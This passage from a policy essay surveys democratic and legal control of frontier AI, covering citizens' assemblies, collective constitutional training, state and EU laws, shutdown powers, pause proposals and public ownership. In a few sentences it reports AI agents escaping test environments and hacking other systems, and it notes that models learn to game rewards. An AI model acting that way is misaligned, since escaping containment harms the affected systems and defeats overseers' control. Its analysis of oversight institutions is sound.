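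On the first day a professor explained how AI works, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and data security. After hearing more experts on the second day, the participants identified eight groups of issues, which they cut to five on the third. On the last day they drafted proposals in small groups, debated them together and settled some disagreements by vote. Staff edited the wording on a large screen while everyone watched.

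The resulting 20 proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. On average, participants came to view AI more favourably, but they opposed letting it make decisions in their place and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". Their opposition is useful evidence about handover because, unlike most poll respondents, they had spent four days on the subject. However, it comes from their closing remarks, not from the 20 proposals.

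EPFL, the Swiss university that hosted the assembly, chose the topic, and the participants chose the issues within it. One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL may have influenced this proposal, since one of its professors gave the introductory lecture. But the participants may just have shared a common Swiss opinion, since 57 per cent of the questionnaire's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. No authority has to act on the proposals, which the organisers call a "working basis" for later debate.

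Forty people are also too few to measure public opinion precisely. If 60 per cent of the population favoured a proposal, a random group of 40 would contain a majority for it only about 87 per cent of the time. An assembly of this size is better at working out a sensible proposal than at measuring public support for it.

### Polis and points of agreement

Online tools can include far more people. In Polis, the best known, participants read short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass, and they can add statements for others to vote on. The software then sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups, and scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it:

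score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

Suppose 1,000 people are split into a group of 700 and a group of 300. In the larger group, 98 per cent agree with statement A, but only 40 per cent of the smaller group do. Statement B has 78 per cent agreement in each group. In an ordinary vote, A would beat B by 81 per cent to 78. In Polis, A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.61, because the larger group's support for A can't make up for the smaller group's dislike of it.

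### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains Claude partly by Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, and training favours the answer that fits better. Anthropic's staff usually write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which the public wrote one instead.

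The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match by race, because the recruiting firm didn't track it. They also left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, since an earlier pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

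Turning the votes into training material took several steps, and the organisers made judgements at each one:

- They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements.
- They kept the statements with the highest Polis scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing list. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723, which with two opinion groups means about 85 per cent agreement in each.
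- They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

They then trained two models that differed only in their principles. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list did about as well as the standard model in tests of knowledge (72.3 per cent against 72.4) and mathematics (85.6 against 85.2), and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two were. The public's model also showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

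These results are encouraging, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is the hard part of many moral decisions. People who agree that an AI should be both helpful and harmless may still disagree about what it should tell a chemistry student about explosives. Participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, so the experiment doesn't show whether discussion would have changed their minds.

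*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the further objection that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The Polis score partly answers this by protecting any minority large enough to form an opinion group, but it doesn't protect smaller or more scattered ones. If blind people made up 3 per cent of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would still score 0.94.

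Anthropic hadn't promised to use the results. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used the public's principles to train a research model, and one of them to train a model it released.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey of preferences

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI set the general question and helped choose the winners, who designed their own methods, including video discussions and new ways of voting.

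OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises several practical problems the teams encountered. Many found that people's views changed often, sometimes from day to day, so a single consultation may soon be out of date. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. A team in the Philippines struggled because speech recognition tools transcribed local languages badly.

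One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for AI that had over 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. It also found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help to guide AI. This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence of the public's ability, since people who enjoy a task may overestimate how well they did it.

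OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models. For *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. They all had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The company chose the prompts, mostly on subjects where reasonable people disagree. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

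People's rankings of answers agreed with the Model Spec about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI calculated this figure by having one of its own models rank the same answers according to the document. OpenAI had already trained that model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from the training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a brief news item, says that OpenAI turned down a popular request for more tailored political content and deferred another for erotica for consenting adults. Its caution about political content is defensible, because participants judged each answer in isolation. One campaign message tailored to one voter may seem harmless, but ten million could distort an election. Still, OpenAI could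 have explained this to participants and asked them again. It also didn't check its final proposals with them.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's forums come closer to a citizens' assembly because participants discuss the questions. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) explains the method, called Deliberative Polling. Participants answer a survey, read arguments for and against each proposal, talk in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

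Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users. The forum covered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat people. One question was whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots.

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its panels, and 9.4 per cent of them went on to take part. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative after weighting. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but it can't reliably correct for differences in people's willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

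The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by between four and nine percentage points in all four countries, including a rise from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States. But the share who believed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points, in Spain and the United States. The views of people who had used chatbots and those who hadn't generally moved closer together.

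A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without taking part in the discussions, which helps to separate the effect of the forum from the effect of that week's news. But 39 per cent of the people invited to the discussions completed the study, compared with 74 per cent of those assigned to the control group, so the people who turned up may have been unusually willing to change their minds.

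In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, PayPal and other companies in a forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that the 503 participants from India and the United States supported using agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for high-risk medical or financial ones. They were more open to letting agents act alone if users had safeguards such as final approval. This distinction is sensible, and a cautious engineer might draw a similar one. The companies were free to ignore the participants' views, since Meta says only that its forums "inform product and policy decisions".

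### Six levels of public power

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for comparing such trials, inspired by the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from L0, where a company or government decides alone, to L5, where the public also controls how and when decisions are made. The table below applies the scale to Anthropic's experiment. Their version of this example stops at L3, and the last two rows extend it to L4 and L5.

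| Level | What the public does | What it would mean for Claude's principles |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Anthropic writes them alone |
| L1 | Gives advice | Anthropic consults the public and uses what it likes, as it did in the experiment |
| L2 | Makes a decision that stands unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance | Anthropic states beforehand on what grounds it may reject a principle |
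| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Anthropic must use the public's principles if it is feasible to do so |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A new public process begins before each major model |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen, under checks and balances | A public body can reopen the principles and change the procedure |

Meta's forums are also at L1, and OpenAI's survey and the Swiss assembly fit the same description. Companies can choose to go further, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts. The board's decisions about individual posts are binding, which puts it at L4. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, and it gave no real power to the fairly representative public it consulted in its forums.

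A higher level isn't always better, because a binding process can commit everyone to a bad decision if the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. Ovadya and colleagues therefore recommend judging a process's quality separately from its power. Quality includes whether participants heard the relevant facts, whether determined lobbyists could manipulate the process, and whether outsiders can check what happened.

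### Public relations and the choice of question

Companies may run these events to look democratic. Meta told Democracy Technologies that its commitment to democratic inputs was "very real", but a company could say this whether or not it was true. Even sincere staff can do little if executives are free to consult the public only when it suits them. OpenAI was also less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in its Model Spec, so participants had the least influence over the most important rules.

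Defenders can answer that advice is better than nothing, and that published results give critics evidence to use against a company later. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* says that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for adopting it. Companies could meet part of that standard now by publishing a reason for every recommendation they reject. Moving to L2 would be a better test of sincerity, because the company would have to commit itself before it knew the results.

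Whoever frames the question also has considerable power. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports that participants in Meta's October 2024 forum discussed the question "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" This assumes that agents should be proactive, so someone who wanted no proactive agents would have had to reject the question. The 2025 forum's questions, which included where users see the most value in agents, have the same fault.

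Organisers can give up some of this power. The Swiss participants picked their own five issues, and Anthropic's participants wrote most of the statements they voted on. An outside body could also set the question and choose the experts. That would help in Switzerland too, where EPFL was the host and a possible beneficiary.

### Difficulty, speed and borders

Sceptics are right that a bus driver can't learn enough about machine learning in four days to settle technical findings. But juries in murder trials hear experts disagree about DNA without doing the tests themselves, and the deliberation trials suggest that ordinary people can handle some questions about AI in the same way. Participants drew a sensible line between low-risk and high-risk tasks and wrote principles that worked in training. There is less evidence about the least informed people, whom Anthropic's experiment excluded.

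Speed is a more serious problem. The Swiss assembly first met on 1 November 2025, and its report appeared the following February. Stanford published the results of Meta's 2023 forum about six months after the event. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would have been long enough for the Swiss assembly's four days of meetings, but not for its report. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* makes a similar point about AI agents, which companies are already releasing while people are still debating how much freedom to give them.

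Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes don't have to be slow. A standing panel that already knew the subject could meet within days, much as a court can hear an urgent case. An assembly could also decide some matters in advance, such as what level of risk is too high, and leave experts to judge whether a new model exceeds that level. Nobody has yet shown that either arrangement would work under commercial pressure.

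A national sample can't represent everyone an AI system affects. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their American sample doesn't represent the rest of the world. OpenAI's survey was more international but included over 300 Americans, whereas a random sample of a thousand people worldwide would include about 40. Organisers could hold a global assembly instead. The campaign group Connected by Data has set out five possible designs, according to The Living Library, including one in which citizens would review international AI summits and scientific reports. A global assembly would be fairer, but there is no world government to carry out its recommendations.

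### Whether to build a system at all

Organisers have mostly asked the public how AI should behave, how people should use it or how governments should manage its effects. None of these trials let participants decide whether a company should train or release a particular system. Huang and colleagues say their method doesn't cover a company's governance decisions, and worry that people might wrongly treat it as suitable for such decisions.

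Yet Ovadya and colleagues think a company has more reason to hand a decision to the public when the decision harms outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Releasing a dangerous model meets all three conditions. Their examples of decisions the public might make include what safety standard a model must meet before release.

Deciding whether to build an AI system would test abilities that the trials so far haven't. Participants might have to weigh a company's promise of new medicines against an outside evaluator's warning, when both sides are uncertain and some of the evidence is secret. Lobbyists would have a strong reason to influence them, whereas they have little when the result is only advice. Participants who thought the danger too great would need to know what other companies and countries would do if the company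 stopped. Participants might decide poorly, as executives and directors sometimes do. They might also choose something between release and a ban. Seger and colleagues suggest, for example, that a public in charge of AI might license a few people to use a high-risk system for everyone's benefit.

Ireland is a promising place to try a citizens' assembly on AI because its politicians have experience of acting on an assembly's advice. It held a referendum on abortion in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution. In late 2024, a jury of 24 people met there to consider AI in healthcare and called for strong legislation (*Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, The Irish Times, 2025). A parliamentary committee has since recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI twice, first in a report covered by Irish Legal News (*Call for citizens’ assembly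 on AI policy and ethics*) and again in June 2026 (*Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, Fine Gael, 2026).

The committee wants the assembly to consider how Ireland should deal with the changes AI brings, which again takes the technology's arrival for granted. If the government calls an assembly, it could also ask members whether companies should be free to build systems that their own staff consider dangerous. An Irish assembly couldn't stop a company from training such a system in Texas, but it could show whether ordinary people can reach a well-informed decision on that question.

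## Laws, regulators and proposed public powers

A citizens' assembly can recommend that an AI company wait, but only a government can require it to. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws covering the most powerful models. These laws mostly require companies to write down their safety plans and report accidents, and they let companies decide whether to train a model.

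### What the existing laws require

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must follow that framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who report safety concerns. The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But no official has to approve the framework, so a company can comply by making weak commitments and keeping them.

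New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets the same revenue threshold as California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company does what it promised, which Californians have to learn from whistleblowers or accidents. None of the three states requires a company to get permission before training a model.

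Some very capable models may also fall outside parts of these laws. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counts operations as the law does, SB 53's duties for each new frontier model don't apply to those models. Legislators can lower the threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve.

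The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. Above that level the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, hundreds of times New York's maximum for a first violation.

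The Commission has used these powers slowly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because companies can't tell which incidents the law covers. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

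Even then, the Commission may lack authority over the most important stage, before a model is released. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests like these, The Next Web reported in October. If they're right, a company could train a dangerous model and run it internally for months before European officials had any power over it.

American officials and campaigners have gone to court instead. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The same month, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze the development of frontier AI, as Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs*. A judge can order a company to stop, and has to hear both sides and give reasons. But nobody can sue until they have a case, and a lawsuit about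 one attack is poorly suited to deciding how fast a whole technology should develop.

### A shutdown by letter

The most drastic intervention so far relied on none of these laws. On 12 June 2026 the American government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using two of its strongest models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The legal scholar Oren Perez notes, in a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026), that the order was an export-control measure and didn't rest on any law made for AI.

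*The Captured Exception*, a blog essay from Harmonious Discourse, describes the order as a single page signed by the Secretary of Commerce without a hearing or court involvement. The secretary at least answered to an elected president, unlike anyone at Anthropic. But people who relied on the models had no chance to object, and a government that can act this way against a dangerous model can do the same to a company it dislikes.

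Informal pressure can also turn into control. The Trump administration set up a testing programme for frontier models by executive order and called it voluntary. According to SmarterX's summary of his essay *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball argues that the programme has become an approval system in practice, and that no company knows what it must do to get a model cleared. He would prefer government-certified independent auditors to check whether each company follows its own published safety framework. Illinois has now enacted something similar. Like California's law, Ball's proposal is weak when a company's framework requires too little.

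### Permission to train

Amodei wants Congress to go much further. His essay announcing Anthropic's training delay also sets out five principles for a federal law. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Parekh (2026) compares this idea to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks.

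The fourth principle is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successor. The fifth is a set of capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching gains in safety. The principles rely on the power to block a model's training as well as its release, which no American official now has under an AI law. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei wants officials to use this power only through a defined administrative process, so that they can't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

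Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days, it would be unable to use its best model to build the next one for between a third and half of the time. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which is about 8 per cent of a 180-day cycle. The legal wait would slow the feedback between one generation of AI and the next but not stop it, because engineers could still use older models.

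This plan would turn several private judgements into public ones. Amodei rejects self-regulation as a complete solution because one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. He also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), which is that Amodei has to assume, but does not argue, that competent, moderately cautious companies can make the risk acceptable. If the assumption is false, officials could follow the procedure perfectly and still approve a model that causes a disaster.

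Congress may not enact any of these proposals. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at Michigan, thinks Republicans may now cooperate because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the threat of a veto because it may push Congress towards lighter rules.

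### A right to halt

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues in his AI Frontiers article *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button* that nationalising AI companies would do more harm than good. He says narrower powers, such as taxation and a right to pause AI, could deal with problems ranging from inequality to catastrophic risk. Companies would keep running their own affairs until officials had a reason to intervene.

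Such a halt right fits the objection about authority well because officials would need to act only on the few models that frighten them, whereas a licensing system makes them judge every model, including the harmless ones. But they can't halt what they don't know about, so the power would be nearly useless without the risk assessments and evaluators in Amodei's plan. It would also need a time limit and a right of appeal, or it would work just like the letter of 12 June.

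Officials also need a way to carry out a shutdown order. The AI Kill Switch Act, which has supporters in both parties, would require companies to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes the idea. A single switch is a real danger, because if hospitals and power stations came to depend on a model, a hacker who gained control of its switch could cause the disaster the switch was meant to prevent.

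### Limits that companies agree among themselves

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. After an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI says, it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September. It says it needs shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

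OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one word, or piece of a word, at a time and gives a probability to each possible next one. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1/*p₁* × 1/*p₂* × … × 1/*pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. If it improves to one in 10, its perplexity falls to 10. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and any company whose model was likely to fall below it would have to prove its safeguards first.

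Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to cooperate, but he argues that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could leave its model's predictions unchanged and still make it much better at hacking or research through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan thinks a perplexity limit would push companies towards this kind of training, which would be counterproductive because systems learn to game rewards. He works for a competitor, but anyone can check his argument without trusting him.

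The larger gap in OpenAI's proposal is political. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but under its proposal the companies would make the agreement and could abandon it. A public body could answer this objection by adopting and enforcing the same limits, but officials would still need a better yardstick.

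### A ban until scientists and the public agree

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. This would reverse the burden of proof. It is the most direct alternative in this debate to relying on private judgement, because its signatories don't ask anyone to trust a particular company or community.

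The proposed ban on superintelligence is very short and leaves the hardest questions to whoever adopts it. Legislators would have to decide which scientists count and how many may dissent. They would also have to choose a referendum, a vote in parliament or a series of citizens' assemblies as the test of public support, since a poll does not give anyone the authority to act. A company may also not know before training that a model will outperform people at nearly everything. A workable ban would therefore have to begin below superintelligence, with a margin of safety, and people would disagree about the size of that margin, as they now do about pacing.

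### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half the stock of the leading AI companies. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) discusses a related plan by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, under which important AI companies would pay a new tax in shares instead of cash. A public trust would hold the shares and have limited powers over how the companies are run.

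Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of ownership spread the gains from AI and which strengthen oversight. These can differ because owning shares in a company does not always bring control of it. At Anthropic's first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion, for example, half the company was worth about $875 billion on paper. But its founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, so a government with half of the ordinary shares might have only about a quarter of the votes. Unless the law also changed the voting rules, voters would get a great deal of money but very little say in how the company is run.

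Owning shares in AI companies can even make a government more lenient towards them. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, warns that AI billionaires may welcome a public stake because they expect to get more back in favourable policies. It cites Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. The fund doesn't seem to have made those companies greener, and dependence on them has held back Norway's climate policy. The essay argues that taxation is better because it shares the rewards without tying the government's income to one company's share price.

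Full public ownership would avoid the problem of votes. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good. Ministers would then answer for every training run, but they would also be judging the safety of their own product, which is a reason to keep the regulator separate from the owner.

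Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that Sanders's plan to take half the stock of AI firms would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Voluntary stakes are also a problem, the Cato Institute (2026) observes, because a company can hardly bargain freely with a government that affects its contracts, energy supply and regulatory approvals. Governments may acquire stakes anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the American government 5 per cent of the company.

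### International bodies

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), possibly with China as a member, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites and account for the material there, so that countries don't have to take one another's word. AI inspectors could try to check chips and data centres in the same way.

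Improving algorithms make limits on AI training harder to verify than limits on uranium. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, then two years from now a training run at a limit of 10²⁶ operations will achieve what would take 9 × 10²⁶ operations today. An inspector who checked only the chips would find every company in compliance while the models grew more dangerous. A treaty's limits would therefore need regular changes, which countries that were slow to sign would usually be slow to approve.

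The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* raises another objection to copying nuclear treaties. It argues that cyberattacks are already so common that no sensible leader would give up the best defensive tools and trust others to punish attackers. This is a good argument against a treaty banning models that can hack, but a weaker one against inspecting the few largest training runs, since a country can accept inspectors and keep its defences. The United States and China have at least begun with something smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei notes the White House took steps to set up in September 2026.

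### Stronger institutions and a more resilient society

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put less weight on any single power to stop AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they reject both defending the status quo and assuming that superintelligence will remake society. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

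Resilience has an advantage over proposals to regulate companies because nobody has to identify the dangerous model in advance. A hospital that can restore its records within an hour is safer from an attacker no matter which model the attacker used or which country it came from. Resilience also doesn't depend on the AI safety community's judgement about what the next model will do. But it assumes that people can recover, so it helps least against a permanent loss of control, which is effective altruists' main worry.

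As a partial answer, *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments build strong regulators now and give them flexible powers and the information to use them, so that they can act decisively if a danger appears. This would cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies. Such a regulator might hold a power like the halt right in reserve.

### The arrangements compared

The table compares these arrangements by who would authorise them, who could hold the decision-makers accountable, whose knowledge they would use, how quickly they could act, how far they would reach abroad and how easily people could undo them. Several proposals omit some of these details, so some entries describe their most likely form.

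| Arrangement | Authorised by | Answerable to | Expertise | Speed | Reach across borders | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | State legislatures | Voters and courts | Companies, plus auditors in Illinois | Reports in days, but no advance permission | Companies active in the state | Easy to amend |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and national governments | Courts, and voters indirectly | AI Office and outside scientists | Slow so far | Models on the EU market | Hard to amend, but officials can lift a restriction |
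| Amodei's plan | Congress | Voters and courts | Agencies, licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Weeks, before training | American companies | A blocked run can start later |
| Halt right | A legislature | Voters, and courts if the law allows appeals | Whatever staff the government keeps ready | Hours or days | One country's companies | Very easy, with a time limit |
| OpenAI's agreed limits | The companies | Nobody yet | The companies | Quick if all agree | Wherever members operate | Too easy, since members can leave |
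| Statement on Superintelligence | Governments that adopt the ban | The public, before the ban ends | A broad range of scientists | Slow by design | Worldwide only if all major powers join | The ban can end, but superintelligence may be permanent |
| Public ownership | A legislature | Ministers and voters | The companies' existing staff | Depends on voting rights | The companies it owns | Expensive to undo |
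| International body | Treaty members | Member governments | Inspectors from many countries | Years to create | All members | Members can withdraw |
| Institutional reform | Existing public bodies | Voters | Many professions | Years to build, quick afterwards | One country at a time | Easy |

Faster interventions tend to have weaker authorisation. In June, officials acted within hours by using a power that no legislature had designed for the purpose, while the arrangements with the widest consent would take years to set up. A legislature can partly solve this problem by authorising a fast power in advance, as it does when it lets firefighters enter a burning house without a warrant. The Amodei plan and the halt right both rely on this idea.

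Officials also have reason to act early because some mistakes can't be undone. If they wrongly halt a training run, they can let it continue a month later, though the delay may harm patients waiting for a cure. But they can't recall a dangerous model once they have let a company publish it for anyone to download.

### A training run next month

Under present American law, a company that finishes its best model on 1 December can start training a much stronger one on 5 January without seeking approval. It has to follow its own published framework, and the state of California may learn about any serious incident within 15 days.

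Under Amodei's plan, the company would first have to complete a risk assessment, which the evaluators embedded there could compare with what they had seen. The December model couldn't help with the work until 30 January if the wait were 60 days, or 1 March if it were 90. The company might still start on 5 January with help from older models, unless the new model was likely to cross a capability threshold without enough new safeguards. In that case, the agency could block the run and give its reasons, and the company could appeal.

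Under a halt right, the company would start on 5 January unless officials stopped it, so the result would depend heavily on how reliable warnings were. If 20 of every 1,000 planned runs were too dangerous, and evaluators flagged 80 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the safe ones, they would flag 16 dangerous runs and 98 safe ones. Only 14 per cent of the warnings would be correct. If a second team with the same error rates independently confirmed a warning, the chance that it was correct would rise to 57 per cent.

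A sensible law would let officials halt a training run for perhaps two weeks on a single warning, and require a second opinion for a longer halt. A two-week delay does little harm compared with a catastrophe, even if six out of seven warnings are false. A year's delay is much harder to justify on the same evidence.

Under its agreed limits, OpenAI would predict the new model's perplexity from smaller training runs. If the prediction fell below the limit, OpenAI would have to prove its safeguards, but it is still undecided to whom. OpenAI could leave the agreement on 4 January if it thought its competitors were about to start anyway.

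### Capture by large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Amodei had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of capture.

A large company can benefit from rules that hurt it if they hurt smaller companies more. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 10 per cent from one that earns $500 million. The state laws reduce this danger by exempting smaller developers from their heaviest duties, and Amodei's plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. But a slowdown can also protect whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,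 points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf takes the warnings as a reason to stop trusting Amodei with so much power.

The details of what companies ask for are better evidence than their motives. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, writing in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), lists requests for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone, and federal preemption, which would stop states from making or enforcing their own rules. An AI-only regulator would deal with and hire from only one industry, which would make it easier for that industry to capture. Immunity is more complicated, because competitors who agree to delay a product may be breaking the law even if the delay is good for everyone. Congress could avoid that problem by setting the limits itself, since companies would then not need to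 agree on them with each other.

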